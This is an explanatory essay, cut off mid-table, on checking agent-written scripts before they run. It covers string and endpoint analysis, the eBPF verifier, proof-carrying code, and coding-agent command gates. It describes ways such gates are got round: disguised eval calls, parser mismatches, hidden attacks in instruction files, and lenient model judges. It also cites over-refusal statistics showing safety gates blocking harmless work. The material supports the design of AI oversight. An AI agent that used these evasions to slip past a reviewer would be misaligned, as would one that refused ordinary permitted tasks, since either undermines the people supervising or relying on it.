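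People used to write these specifications by hand, which is slow and can introduce errors. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specifications for PaSh, a tool that speeds up shell scripts, always allowed it to split the input of `grep` into pieces and process them separately. With the option `-c`, `grep` counts matching lines, so splitting the input would give several partial counts instead of one total.

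The Caruca system derives specifications by running commands and observing their effects. A language model first extracts a command's options and argument types from its manual page. Caruca then generates many ways to call the command, with up to four options each, and combines them with different file systems, in which a path may lead to a file, an empty directory, a non-empty directory or nothing. For `rm` alone, this produces 8,749,056 combinations. Caruca runs each one in a sandbox, records its system calls and compares the files before and after. Fixed rules then turn the results into preconditions and postconditions without using the language model, so the model's mistakes mostly affect which options get tested.

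The evaluation covered 60 commands that already had hand-written specifications for Shseer, PaSh or two other tools. Caruca produced correct specifications for all except `git`, which needs a repository that Caruca doesn't create. With Caruca's specifications, Shseer found the bug in all 12 of its test scripts. The language model described the options of 116 out of 120 commands without error. When Caruca tried up to two options at a time, it finished or was on course to finish 103 of the 120 commands within an hour, and all but one within a day.

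Lamprou and colleagues also collected 666,468 command calls from scripts on GitHub to check how much of real shell use these tests cover. They report that Caruca's tests cover 97.78% of the calls, but only 10% were exact matches. The other calls count as covered because they differ from a tested call in ways that they treat as unimportant, such as a different file name, text argument or number of files. Ignoring those differences is sensible for `rm` but not, as Lamprou and colleagues point out, for `xargs`, which runs whatever command its arguments name. When they ignored differences in text only for commands that just print or filter it, such as `echo` and `grep`, the matches fell to 236,048, or 35%. That count is probably too strict, since it doesn't yet allow for different numbers of files.

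A specification derived from runs also can't include behaviour that didn't occur in those runs. Caruca doesn't vary environment variables, and its file systems contain no symbolic links. If `b` is a link to an existing file, `cp a b` normally overwrites that file. Even a sound analyser would miss that change if its specification mentioned only `b`.

Caruca also cannot specify a command that has no documentation, such as a helper program the agent just wrote. The reviewer has the helper's code, though, and can analyse it together with the script that calls it.

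## When can a reviewer compute which endpoints a script will contact?

An *endpoint* is a network destination with a host, a port and a protocol. A script usually builds a web address as text and passes it to a library, which reads the host from that text. If the rule is a list of allowed hosts, the reviewer needs to know whether the script can build an address with a host outside the list. As with file paths, this depends on where the pieces of text come from.

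The nine-line report script builds its address as `"https://" + region + ".example.com/log"`. Because `region` is the constant `"eu"`, the script can contact only `eu.example.com`. If a setting picked `region` from `["eu", "us", "ap"]`, the script could contact any of three hosts, and the analyser could look up each one in the allowed list.

Suppose instead that line 2 is `region = input()`. The address still ends in `.example.com/log`, so the host may seem certain to belong to example.com. But a user could type `other.net/`, which gives `https://other.net/.example.com/log`. The host ends at the first slash after `https://`, so the script would contact `other.net`. The sound answer is therefore "any host", unless the script checks the input first:

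```
if not re.fullmatch("[a-z]+-[a-z]+", region):
    raise SystemExit
```

After this check, `region` can only be two lowercase words joined by a hyphen, such as "eu-west". Using `re.match` would not be enough, because it tests only the beginning of the text and would accept `eu-west.other.net/`.

### Comparing a host pattern with the allowed list

The possible hosts now form a *regular pattern*, which describes a set of texts using fixed characters, alternatives and repetition. A list of allowed hosts is also a regular pattern, even if it contains wildcards. An algorithm can always decide whether every text that fits one regular pattern also fits another.

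Suppose the list allows any host that consists of a name followed by `.example.com`, where the name contains only lowercase letters and hyphens and begins and ends with a letter. The script's hosts have the same ending, so it is enough to compare the names. The algorithm reads a name one character at a time and tracks its position in both patterns. It can reach only four combinations:

| | Position in the script's pattern | Position in the list's pattern | Next, after a letter | Next, after a hyphen | Can the script's name end here? | Does the list allow a name that ends here? |
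|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing read yet | Nothing read yet | 2 | Impossible | No | No |
| 2 | In the first word | Just after a letter | 2 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Just after the hyphen | Just after a hyphen | 4 | Impossible | No | No |
| 4 | In the second word | Just after a letter | 4 | Impossible | Yes | Yes |

The script could build a forbidden host only if some row had "yes" in the sixth column and "no" in the seventh. No row does, so the list allows every host the script can build. If the check on `region` were `[a-z]+-[a-z]*`, which makes the second word optional, a name could also end in row 3. The shortest path there is one letter and a hyphen, so the algorithm would report `a-.example.com` as a host the list doesn't allow.

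The search always ends, because the number of combinations is at most the product of the numbers of positions in the two patterns. The list's pattern must be in a form where each text leads to a single position. Rewriting a pattern into that form can make it exponentially larger, but lists of hosts are usually simple. A mistake in the list is a more likely problem than its size. For example, a rule that allows every host ending in `example.com`, without a dot in front, also allows `badexample.com`.

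### Which conditions on text are decidable?

Scripts also compare unknown strings with each other, measure their lengths and edit them. In a script without loops, each path gives a list of conditions on the inputs, called *string constraints*. To find out whether the script can contact a forbidden host, an analyser has to decide whether any inputs satisfy all the constraints on some path that leads to a request to that host.

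A *word equation* states that two texts are equal, where each text is a sequence of fixed characters and unknowns. *Formal Languages via Theories over Strings* (2022) gives the example xaby = ybax, where x and y are unknown. One solution is to leave x empty and set y to "a", which makes both sides "aba". Gennady Makanin proved in 1977 that an algorithm can decide whether any given word equation has a solution. An algorithm can still decide this when the unknowns also have to fit regular patterns.

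Existing tools can still fail on such equations. Eisenhofer, Seiser and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving String Equations via Powers and Parikh Images*, write that equations whose unknowns depend on each other remain very challenging for the best solvers. Their method handles more of them, but it may run forever if there is no solution. A reviewer needs an answer in that case, because "no solution" would clear the script.

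Nobody knows whether the problem stays decidable when a script can also compare lengths, as in `len(a) == len(b)`. *The Diophantine Problem with constraints in some free-by-cyclic groups* (Ciobanu, Gray and Levine, 2026) calls this a major open question. A proof of undecidability would give a new proof that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable, a connection that *(Un)Decidability Results for Word Equations with Length and Regular Expression Constraints* (2013) credits to Yuri Matiyasevich.

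Other additions are known to make the problem undecidable. One is counting particular letters. Another, according to *A Survey on String Constraint Solving* (2020), is combining lengths, linear arithmetic and conversion between text and numbers. A third is replacing every occurrence of some text, as Python's `replace` does. Lin and Barceló (2015), in *String Solving with Word Equations and Transducers*, proved that allowing both joining and replacing makes the problem undecidable, even if the only replacements erase certain characters.

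### Straight-line scripts

Lin and Barceló's undecidability proof depends on conditions that relate the same strings to each other in several ways. Code that builds an address seldom imposes such conditions. A path through a script is *straight-line* if the script computes each variable once, from inputs or earlier variables, and tests variables only against regular patterns. The script may still reassign a variable, because the analyser can give each new value its own name.

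Lin and Barceló proved that straight-line constraints are decidable if the script only joins texts and makes edits that can be done by a *finite-state transducer*, a machine with a fixed amount of memory that reads a text character by character and writes out a changed version, for example with every underscore turned into a hyphen. If any inputs satisfy the constraints, some inputs within a certain length do, so a finite search is enough. That length is doubly exponential in the size of the constraints, and even the best algorithm can take doubly exponential time. The problem stays decidable if the script also compares lengths, counts letters or looks up the position of a fixed word.

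A template can insert text that is itself unknown, as in `url = template.replace("{region}", region)`. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017) proved in *What Is Decidable about String Constraints with the ReplaceAll Function (Technical Report)* that this case is decidable too. Suppose an analyser must determine whether `url` can match a pattern of forbidden addresses. Inserting `region` moves the matcher from one position in the pattern to another. The pattern has finitely many positions, so there are finitely many sets of such moves to check. `url` can match if, for some set, the template matches when every placeholder makes one of those moves, and some value of `region` can make all of them. Both conditions can be checked using only regular patterns, without reasoning about the replacement itself.

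Adding a comparison of two lengths makes this version undecidable. Let `x` be "aaa" and `y` be "aa". Then `x.replace("a", y)` is "aaaaaa", which has 3 × 2 = 6 letters. Replacing multiplies lengths and joining adds them, so a script can build two texts whose lengths are the values of any two polynomials with positive coefficients. Deciding whether the lengths can be equal then amounts to Hilbert's tenth problem. Chen and colleagues also proved the problem undecidable if the text to be replaced is unknown.

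Each answer in the table covers every loop-free script that uses only the listed features. The example lines are often easy to analyse on their own.

| Features | Example | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns | `re.fullmatch("[a-z]+", region)` | Yes |
| Word equations and regular patterns | `old + "-" + name == name + "-" + new` | Yes |
| Word equations and lengths | The same, with `len(old) == len(name)` | Open |
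| Word equations and letter counts | The same, with `old.count("a") == name.count("a")` | No |
| Word equations, lengths, arithmetic and number conversion | `len(host) == int(port)` | No |
| Joining, replacing and free comparison | `a == b + c and a.replace("-", "") == b.replace("_", "")` | No |
| Straight-line, fixed replacements, lengths | `host = region.replace("_", "-") + ".example.com"` | Yes |
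| Straight-line, unknown text inserted | `url = template.replace("{region}", region)` | Yes |
| The same, with lengths | `len(url) == len(template)` | No |
| Straight-line, unknown text replaced | `url = template.replace(old, region)` | No |
| "Not in", with regular patterns | `token not in url` | Yes |

Whether the last row, where `token` does not occur in `url`, is decidable was an open question until recently. A word equation can express that `token` does occur by setting `url` equal to some text, then `token`, then some more text. Expressing that it doesn't occur means ruling out every choice of surrounding text, and statements about every possible text are undecidable for word equations in general. Havlena, Holík and Lengál (2025), in *Negated String Containment is Decidable (Technical Report)*, found an algorithm for this particular statement. The algorithm also helps with Python's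 `find`, since a position is the first occurrence only if there is no earlier one.

The straight-line restriction seems mild in practice. Chen and colleagues report that all of the more than 50,000 test cases in a standard benchmark, generated from JavaScript web applications, satisfy it. But those cases come from individual paths through the applications, and a script with a loop can have infinitely many paths, so the benchmark doesn't show how often an agent's complete script would satisfy the restriction.

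### A pattern that covers every possible address

For scripts with loops, an analyser can compute a regular pattern that contains every text a variable could hold. Aske Simon Christensen, Anders Møller and Michael Schwartzbach developed a well-known method for Java in 2003. It turns assignments into the rules of a grammar and then replaces the grammar with a regular pattern that covers at least as much. Consider this loop:

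```
host = "example.com"
for part in parts:
    host = part + "." + host
```

Under the grammar's two rules, a host is either `example.com` or a part followed by a dot and another host. If every part is a lowercase word, the pattern is "any number of lowercase words, each followed by a dot, and then `example.com`". This pattern matches exactly the hosts the grammar produces, and the analyser can compare it with the allowed list as before.

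The method loses precision when a script uses one unknown text twice. Lin and Barceló give the example of a text y that contains only a's or only b's. Doubling y never produces "ab", but an analyser that describes each copy separately includes "ab" in its pattern. Similarly, if `region` is "eu" or "us", the host `region + "." + region + ".example.com"` has two possible values, but the pattern allows four, including `eu.us.example.com`.

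An analyser can report extra hosts when two variables change together. For example, a script might build a host by joining `region` and `domain`, where the domain is `example.com` when `region` is "eu" and `example.cn` when it is "cn". If the analyser summarises the two variables separately, it will also report `eu.example.cn`, which the script may never contact. The script's author can avoid this by storing the complete hosts in a dictionary and looking them up by region.

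A regular pattern also can't require two parts of a text to grow by equal amounts. If each pass through a loop adds "a." at the front of an address and "/b" at the end, the pattern will match addresses with different numbers of each. This rarely matters for a list of hosts, because the host doesn't depend on how many times "/b" follows it.

### Hosts that the script's text doesn't reveal

Even an exact description of every address in a script can leave out hosts that the script will contact, because a server can reply with a *redirect*, which gives another address to try. Python's requests library follows redirects by default. Without `allow_redirects=False` on line 9, the sound answer for the report script would be "any host", although its text contains only one. The library usually turns a redirected post into a plain fetch, but for two kinds of redirect it sends the data again, so the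 list of file names could reach the new host. A script that needs redirects can turn off automatic redirects and check each new host before contacting it.

The same problem arises when a script takes an address from an earlier reply:

```
reply = requests.get("https://eu.example.com/log", allow_redirects=False).json()
requests.get(reply["next"], allow_redirects=False)
```

The server can put any address in the `next` field of its reply, so a sound analysis must again answer "any host". If the server supplied a page number instead, the script could request `"https://eu.example.com/log?page=" + str(int(reply["next"]))`. The host is then constant, and `int` fails on anything but a number.

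The effect of name resolution depends on whether the rule identifies a host by its name or as a particular machine. Before connecting, the computer looks up the numerical address for `eu.example.com` in the domain name system. Whoever controls that name can point it at another machine, including one inside the user's private network. If the rule lists names, the sound answer is still `eu.example.com`. If it forbids particular machines, the sound answer is "any machine", so the script has to look up the address once, check it and connect to that same address. With `https`, the library also checks that the server holds a certificate for the name, but only after the script has contacted the machine. The library may also send everything through a proxy named in an environment variable, which the reviewer can set before the run.

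A library can make requests of its own, for instance to look for updates or report usage. If the analyser has neither the library's code nor a reliable description of it, the sound answer is "any host". The analyser can give a useful answer if the script uses a fixed version of the library with a checked description. The same applies to other programs that a script starts. Metere treats a child process as capable of every effect unless the analyser has also examined the child's code.

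The worst case is a script that executes code it has built or downloaded. A script that runs `exec(requests.get(url).text)` could contact any host and delete any file it has permission to delete. Metere therefore assigns every possible effect to a script that can reach such a call. But his published implementation finds these calls by matching patterns in the text, and a search for the word `eval` would miss `getattr(builtins, "ev" + "al")`.

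Often a script doesn't need to execute text as code. If the text contains only data, `json.loads` can read it without running it. If the text selects one of a few operations, a dictionary can map each permitted name to a function that the analyser has already checked.

If static analysis still returns "any host", someone can declare the permitted endpoints and have a sandbox enforce them. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses permissions in this form, for example as a connection to a named host on port 22. To test whether each declared permission is necessary, its system removes one at a time, has the agent repeat the task and checks whether the result still passes the tests. When applied to project instruction files for coding agents, the system flagged all 314 files that contained hidden attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. All the malicious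 files came from one benchmark. A permission that is unnecessary for the tested task may also be necessary for another task in the same project.

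## Can a reviewer refuse every script it cannot analyse?

A reviewer can refuse a script when the analyser's most precise result is "any host" or "any file", even though that result doesn't show that the script is dangerous. A reviewer that always does this doesn't have to decide whether every script can break the rule. It only needs a set of scripts whose membership it can check, containing the scripts people need and none that can break the rule. The halting problem doesn't rule out such a set, but the set will always leave out some harmless scripts.

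### Admitting enough scripts instead of all of them

Let P be the set of scripts that keep the rule. Let O be the scripts in P that the reviewer must admit, such as those that do a company's routine jobs. The other scripts in P are optional. A *separator* is a set A with O ⊆ A ⊆ P, so it contains every script the reviewer must admit and none that can break the rule. Pérez-Acle proves the following as his Theorem 4.

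*A reviewer that always reaches a verdict, admits everything in O and admits nothing outside P exists exactly when some separator is decidable. If the reviewer may leave some scripts waiting forever, it exists exactly when some separator is confirmable.*

To prove this, suppose such a reviewer exists. The scripts it admits form a separator, and running the reviewer decides that set. Conversely, if an algorithm decides some separator, a reviewer can run it on each script and admit the script if the result is yes. The same argument works for a procedure that confirms every script in a separator but may never return a result for other scripts.

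If O is all of P, the only separator is P itself, and the earlier impossibility results apply. The theorem becomes useful when O is smaller. Suppose the rule is "delete nothing outside `/srv/reports`", and O contains the nine-line report script with `folder` set to `/srv/reports` and `region` set to "eu", "us" or "ap". O is then a separator itself, because an algorithm can compare any submitted text with its three scripts. A sound analyser that always stops gives a larger separator, because the scripts it clears form a decidable set and none of them can break the rule. The reviewer has to find out whether that set includes the scripts people need.

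Making most safe scripts optional doesn't always help. Suppose the rule is "never delete F", and O contains only the safe scripts of the form "simulate M on w, then delete F", which are those where M never halts on w. A procedure that confirmed membership in a separator would then confirm, for every such M and w, that M never halts on w, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle shows that a reviewer that must never admit a forbidden script can do no more with random choices than without them.

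### The safe script that a rulebook leaves out

Instead of a list of scripts, a reviewer might use a rulebook that accepts certificates. A *certificate* is a finite piece of evidence that a script keeps the rule, and a fixed program, `verify`, checks it and always stops. The rulebook is sound if no script that can break the rule has a valid certificate. For every sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe script that the rulebook leaves out. For the rule "never delete F", it looks like this:

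```
1  import os, itertools
2  for c in itertools.count():
3      if verify(own_text(), c):
4          os.remove("F")
5          break
```

The loop goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which stand for all possible certificates. As before, `own_text` rebuilds the script's text. If some number were a valid certificate for this script, the script would find it and delete F, so the rulebook would have certified a script that breaks the rule. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for this script. The search never ends and the script never deletes F, so the script is safe, but the rulebook can't confirm that.

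The script is the code of `verify` plus a fixed-length wrapper, so a rulebook of n bits omits a safe script of about n bits. Adding this script to the rulebook as a special case changes `verify`, and the same construction then produces another safe script that the new rulebook omits. Pérez-Acle built the script for four sound checks of 64 to 409 characters. Each script was 938 to 949 characters longer than its check. No check certified its script, and no script performed the forbidden act within 100,000 steps.

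Nobody needs a script like this, so refusing it does no harm. Refusing ordinary scripts does more harm, and a crude test refuses many of them. Pérez-Acle applied the test "contains no forbidden instruction" to every finite model with three, four or five states. The test never admitted an unsafe model, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. The models it wrongly refused contain a forbidden instruction in a state that no run reaches, and larger models can have more such states. For confidentiality, the share of safe models admitted by the test "publishes nothing" fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

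Undecidability causes none of this loss, because exact algorithms exist for finite models. A better test would recover it.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, for instance to filter network traffic. These programs, which use an instruction set called eBPF, could crash the machine or read other users' data if they were faulty, so the kernel contains a *verifier* that refuses every program it can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle lists the verifier as a working example of a decidable separator.

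The verifier goes through the instructions without running them on real data:

1. At the start, it records what each of the eleven registers (the processor's storage slots for single values) contains. One points to the program's input and another to its stack, which holds 512 bytes. The program can't read the others until it has written to them.
2. After each instruction, it updates the record. For a number, it keeps the lowest and highest possible values and any individual bits that are certain. For a pointer, it keeps the kind of memory and the possible distance from the start.
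3. At a branch, it follows both sides and uses the test to narrow the ranges. After `if (i < 16)`, a number `i` that can't be negative lies between 0 and 15 on one side.
4. At each memory access, it checks that every possible address is one the program may use. If a lookup can come back empty, the program must test for that first.
5. If a path arrives at an instruction in a situation that an earlier safe path already covered, the verifier stops following it.

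Until 2019 the verifier refused all programs with loops. It now follows a loop one pass at a time until every path has left the loop. It refuses the program if exactly the same program state recurs, since the loop might then run forever, or if it has followed more than a million instructions across all paths. For longer loops, a program can call a kernel function that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times. The kernel enforces the number of passes, so the verifier doesn't have to follow each one.

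The verifier refuses some programs that are plainly safe. Suppose `table` has 16 entries and `i` is a byte from outside, so that it can be anything from 0 to 255:

```
1  if (i * i < 256)
2      x = table[i];
```

If the square of `i` is below 256, `i` is at most 15, so line 2 never reads past the end of the table. But the verifier uses the test on line 1 to narrow only the range of the product, so on line 2 it still has 0 to 255 as the range of `i` and refuses the program. It accepts the program if the author writes `i < 16` instead, so this verdict also depends on how the test is worded.

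This kind of check works partly because eBPF programs can call only a fixed list of kernel functions, and the verifier has a description of each. A Python script, however, can call any library on the machine, so a reviewer who wanted a similar verifier for agents would have to restrict them to a small language with a fixed list of described functions.

The verifier is also a complicated program, and it has had bugs. At a hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used an error in the verifier's range calculations to gain administrator rights. Many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

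### Scripts that come with a proof

The eBPF verifier has to work out for itself why a program is safe. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the author supplies a proof and the reviewer only checks it. It works as follows:

1. The reviewer publishes the rule as a set of conditions, such as "whenever the program deletes a file, the path lies inside `/srv/reports`".
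2. A tool turns the program into a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the program meets the conditions.
3. The author proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The reviewer computes the formula again from the program it received and checks every step of the proof.

The reviewer doesn't need to trust the author. If someone alters the program before it reaches the reviewer, the formula may change too. The reviewer refuses the program unless the proof is still valid for the formula, in which case the altered program is also safe.

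A script's author can help the reviewer by attaching a statement that can be hard to find but is easy to check. Take the script that starts with `x` at 10 and subtracts 2 while `x` is above 1. The interval analyser refused it because it allowed for `x` ending at 1, which would trigger the deletion. The author could attach the statement "`x` is even and not negative", which the reviewer can check in three steps. The statement is true at the start, because `x` is 10. If it is true before a pass through the loop, `x` is at least 2, because the loop runs only while `x` is above 1, so the statement is still true after the script subtracts 2. When the loop ends, `x` is at most 1, so it must be 0, the only even number from 0 to 1. The script therefore never reaches the deletion.

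Pérez-Acle classifies the set of programs with such proofs as a confirmable separator that leaves out infinitely many safe programs. The reviewer still never has to wait, because it checks only the proof it received and refuses the script if that proof fails.

### Can agents write the proofs?

For a long time, the main obstacle was that experts took far longer to write proofs about programs than to write the programs. Language models have changed this. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, models had to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, 44% in Verus, a checker for Rust, and 27% in Lean, a general proof language. The tasks differ between languages, so these rates can't be used to rank the languages. On an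 older test, in which models only had to complete the proofs of existing Dafny programs, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved quickly since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

A 44% success rate would be alarming for a reviewer's verdicts, but it is tolerable for an author's proofs because the agent can try again when a proof fails. Even a hundred failed attempts don't make the checker any more likely to accept a false proof. The checker must, however, reject proofs that use Dafny's `assume` statement or Lean's `sorry` keyword, both of which let an author skip a step without proving it.

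Most benchmark tasks involve self-contained functions, such as sorting a list, rather than scripts that act on files and networks. To prove something about a Python script, the agent needs a precise description of Python, the file system and every library function the script calls.

It would be easier to have agents write such scripts in Dafny, which can translate its programs into Python. The reviewer could supply a `delete` function that requires its path to lie inside `/srv/reports`, and Dafny would reject any script for which it couldn't prove this at every call. The agent would supply the missing statements about loops. Someone would still have to make sure that `delete` behaves as described on the real machine, including when part of the path is a link.

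### Comparing a skill's effects with its permissions

In May 2026 Metere applied the idea of proof-carrying code to agent skills. Under his proposal, each skill has one of four verification levels and lists its *capabilities*, which are the kinds of effect it may have and the files or hosts it may affect. At the lowest level, the agent's software asks a person before every irreversible action. At the highest, it no longer asks about declared actions, so a skill verified in error can take those actions without a human check.

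A skill must pass three checks to reach the highest level. First, an analyser over-approximates each script's effects and compares them with the declared capabilities. Second, the software that carries out the model's tool calls must reject every undeclared kind of call. Third, a search of call sequences up to a fixed length must find none that would change something without a matching approved entry in the log. Metere argues that a skill that passes all three never exceeds its declared capabilities, provided the software keeps comparing its log with what happened. He gives only proof sketches, and they assume a sound analyser and correct agent software.

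In one worked example, a skill fetches web pages from example.com and summarises them. It declares network access and read access to a cache directory. The analysis shows that the script also writes to the cache, so the author has to declare the write access or change the script. A reviewer who read only the declaration would have missed the write.

The evidence is thin. It consists of this example, a demonstration skill and 53 automated tests. The tests check that the software works as designed, but they don't measure how often it is wrong about real skills. The theorem doesn't cover the published code, because the code's pattern search isn't sound. The example also uses a solver to search sequences of 100 calls, but the published code tries every sequence, which Metere considers practical for up to 8 calls.

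Metere says the design has the exact structure of proof-carrying code, but in the static check the script's author supplies nothing that makes the reviewer's work easier. When a skill loads, the agent's software repeats the whole analysis and compares the result with the stored one. This catches a script that someone changed after signing, but not an effect that the analysis missed the first time.

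### How coding agents screen shell commands

Most coding agents in use today don't refuse everything they can't analyse. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven agents in *Harness Engineering*.

Some coding agents start from a list of permitted commands. Mistral Vibe automatically approves simple reading commands such as `ls` and `cat`. Codex lets users write rules that match the beginning of a command and allow it, forbid it or require approval. A rule can include examples of commands it should or shouldn't match, which Codex tests when it loads the rules. If a command needs approval, a separate model session compares it with a written policy, and a late or garbled answer counts as a refusal.

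Others start from a list of dangerous commands. Hermes, from Nous Research, compares each command with 47 dangerous patterns after undoing common disguises. OpenCode has no such list. It parses each command and by default allows nearly everything inside the project directory, but requires approval before a command touches files elsewhere. OpenHands has the model rate the risk of its own actions and can combine this with ratings from other analysers. It uses the highest rating and treats a crashed analyser as reporting high risk.

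A list of permitted commands is a separator if every command on it is harmless with all the arguments the rule allows. A list of dangerous commands is not a separator, because it lets through every command that isn't on it. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that a gate can also interpret a command differently from the shell.

### CARE and its error rates

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more careful screen for single shell commands. The screen first rewrites a command into a standard form, removing wrappers and decoding simple disguises. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for its structure, the kind of operation, the paths it touches and its match with 139 known attack patterns. The path score treats reading as less risky than writing, so displaying a system file scores lower than changing it.

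CARE takes a weighted average of the scores. It allows a command if the average is below 0.15 and blocks it if the average is 0.35 or above. For averages in between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise passes it to a language model. In one example, a command that arranged for another script to run when the shell closed scored 0.18, and the language model identified it as dangerous and blocked it.

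On 549 test commands, CARE caught 75.91% of the 220 dangerous ones and wrongly blocked three (0.91%) of the 329 safe ones. It called the model only 23 times and took an average of 2.32 milliseconds per command. On three sets of unfamiliar commands, it blocked between 8.13% and 13.04% of the safe ones, roughly ten times the earlier rate. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of commands are dangerous, CARE would block about 76 dangerous commands in every 10,000, miss 24 and wrongly block 90. More than half of its refusals would then be mistaken.

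Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous commands. The table shows the results when CARE runs without the language model and blocks everything at or above the lower threshold.

| Lower threshold | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.82% | 26.14% |
| 0.10 | 96.82% | 23.10% |
| 0.15 (default) | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| 0.20 | 65.00% | 1.82% |
| 0.30 | 35.91% | 1.52% |

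Even at a threshold of 0.05, CARE lets through seven of the 220 dangerous commands. It scores commands by their signs of danger, so a command with few signs gets a low score whether it is harmless or merely unfamiliar. Stricter thresholds therefore don't make CARE cleanly separate dangerous commands from harmless ones. It would have to refuse commands it has no description of to do that.

The language model reduces false alarms, but it can also let attacks through. In another test, a model wrote 600 commands from descriptions of attacks. Without a guard, 74.83% of them ran successfully in a test container. CARE reduced this to 37.33% without its language model, but only to 52.50% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that CARE's language model was too lenient because the same model had written the attacks.

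CARE also checks each command without the user's request or the earlier commands, so it can miss an attack whose individual steps look harmless. Liu and colleagues say CARE only partly reduces risk and recommend using a sandbox as well.

### When refusals lead users to loosen the rules

A reviewer that refuses too many scripts gives no protection if its users switch it off. Liu and colleagues' comparison shows how much broad refusal can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. They used Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, as a gate on 300 harmless shell tasks. It blocked 131 commands, and the share of tasks completed fell from 57.33% with no gate to 36.67%. When the agent had up to five turns per task, the share fell from 65.33% to 49.33%, so further attempts made up for some of the refusals, but not most. CARE blocked one command in the first test and four in the second, and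 barely changed the share of tasks completed.

Coding agents make it easy to loosen approval rules. Barbaste and colleagues describe a mode in Gemini CLI that approves every action, intended for automated scripts, and a similar profile in Mistral Vibe. OpenCode offers to remember an approval for a whole family of commands, such as everything that begins with `git commit`. The study examines the code, so it doesn't measure how often people use such options or whether they do so because of refusals. But someone whose agent can't finish a third of its usual work will probably look for one of these options.

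This is a good argument only against separators that leave out common tasks. The reviewer can record which harmless scripts it refuses and extend the set to cover them. It can also tell the agent why it refused a script, so that the agent can rewrite it in a form the analyser accepts, or the reviewer can send the script to a trial run in a snapshot. A few prohibitions can stay in force in every mode. Hermes blocks twelve kinds of command, such as deleting the root directory or formatting a disk, even when the user has turned off all other approvals. It reads the approval setting only once, at the start, so malicious text that reaches the agent later can't change it.

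### What a passed check leaves open

Passing a check shows only that a script has the property being checked. The eBPF verifier shows that a program will stop and access memory safely. A program that drops every incoming network packet passes, even though it cuts the machine off from the network. Metere notes a similar gap in his own method, because a model can reveal confidential information in an ordinary message to the user without using any of the capabilities that a skill has to declare.

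Users may mistake a narrow check for a broad one. Pi, one of the agents in Barbaste and colleagues' study, has no built-in sandbox because, according to its documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". But Pi's tools then run with all of the user's permissions, so having no sandbox is safer only if misunderstanding a partial one would do great harm. The reviewer would usually do better to state, with each approval, which rule it checked.

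## Can a language model or a person judge what an analyser cannot settle?

Instead of refusing every script that the analyser can't decide, a reviewer can pass such scripts to a language model or a person. Either may notice facts that an analyser's summaries lose. For example, if `x` starts at 10 and a loop keeps subtracting 2, `x` stays even. Either can also consider what the user asked for, which the code alone doesn't show. But both make mistakes, and will sometimes let a harmful script through.

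### A language model is an algorithm too

A language model produces each token by arithmetic on a fixed set of numbers and the text so far, and the software around it stops it after a set number of tokens. A model that reads a script and always answers "safe" or "unsafe" is therefore an algorithm that always stops. The impossibility proofs don't depend on how an algorithm reaches its answers, so they apply to a trained model as much as to a hand-written analyser. If the model has to answer for every script, some answers will be wrong. Retraining it produces a different algorithm, which fails on different scripts.

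Still, the model may never meet a script it is bound to get wrong. The usual construction puts the reviewer's own code inside the script, and Pérez-Acle concludes that a learned classifier must err or abstain on some script of about its own size. For a large model, that script might be hundreds of gigabytes long, far more than the model can read, so a reviewer could refuse it for its length.

Short scripts can be just as hard to judge, though. To judge every script of a few hundred characters correctly, a model would have to be right about Goldbach's conjecture and many other open problems that can be written as a short search loop.

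### Asking several times

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model may call a script safe once and unsafe the next time. That suggests a way out. Perhaps a model could be wrong now and then about any script, but right most of the time about each one, and a majority vote would remove the errors. Pérez-Acle proves that no such model exists for an undecidable rule. *If a randomised reviewer gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every script, then an algorithm that uses no randomness can decide the rule.*

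To prove it, treat the random choices as coin flips, with at most one flip per step. The new algorithm works as follows:

1. For s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, simulate the reviewer's first s steps once for each of the 2ˢ possible sequences of s flips.
2. Work out the share of sequences on which the reviewer has answered "safe" by then, and the share on which it has answered "unsafe".
3. As soon as one share exceeds 1/2, stop and return that answer.

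As s grows, the share for the right answer rises towards the probability that the reviewer ever gives it. That probability is at least 2/3, so the share eventually passes 1/2. The share for the wrong answer never exceeds 1/3. The algorithm therefore always stops with the right answer, which is impossible for an undecidable rule.

The argument works for any probability above 1/2. So for every randomised reviewer there is a script on which it is right no more than half the time, and taking more samples won't help with that script. (Nobody could use the algorithm in practice, since a reviewer that flips 1,000 coins has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to simulate.)

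Both results rule out a reviewer that is reliable on *every* script, and they hold even if the reviewer misjudges only one. A model could still be right about nearly all the scripts it reviews. Most ordinary scripts behave well for a simple reason, such as a loop that goes through a list once, and a model may recognise the reason even when an analyser has no way to express it. Experiments are needed to find out how often this works.

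### A test on 2,328 programs

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on the termination problems from SV-COMP 2025, an annual competition for program-verification tools. The set contains 2,328 C programs, about a third of which can run forever. The possible answers for each program were that it stops on every input, that it doesn't, or that the result is unknown.

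A model that answered "can run forever" also had to supply a *witness*, a graph of a path through the program that returns to its starting point and so can repeat endlessly. If a program adds 2 to `x` while `x` is even, the witness is a path on which `x` starts even and each pass leads back to the top of the loop. UAutomizer, one of the competition's tools, then checked whether the path was possible.

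The competition's scoring punishes errors heavily, and punishes misses most:

| Answer | If the program always stops | If it can run forever |
|---|---|---|
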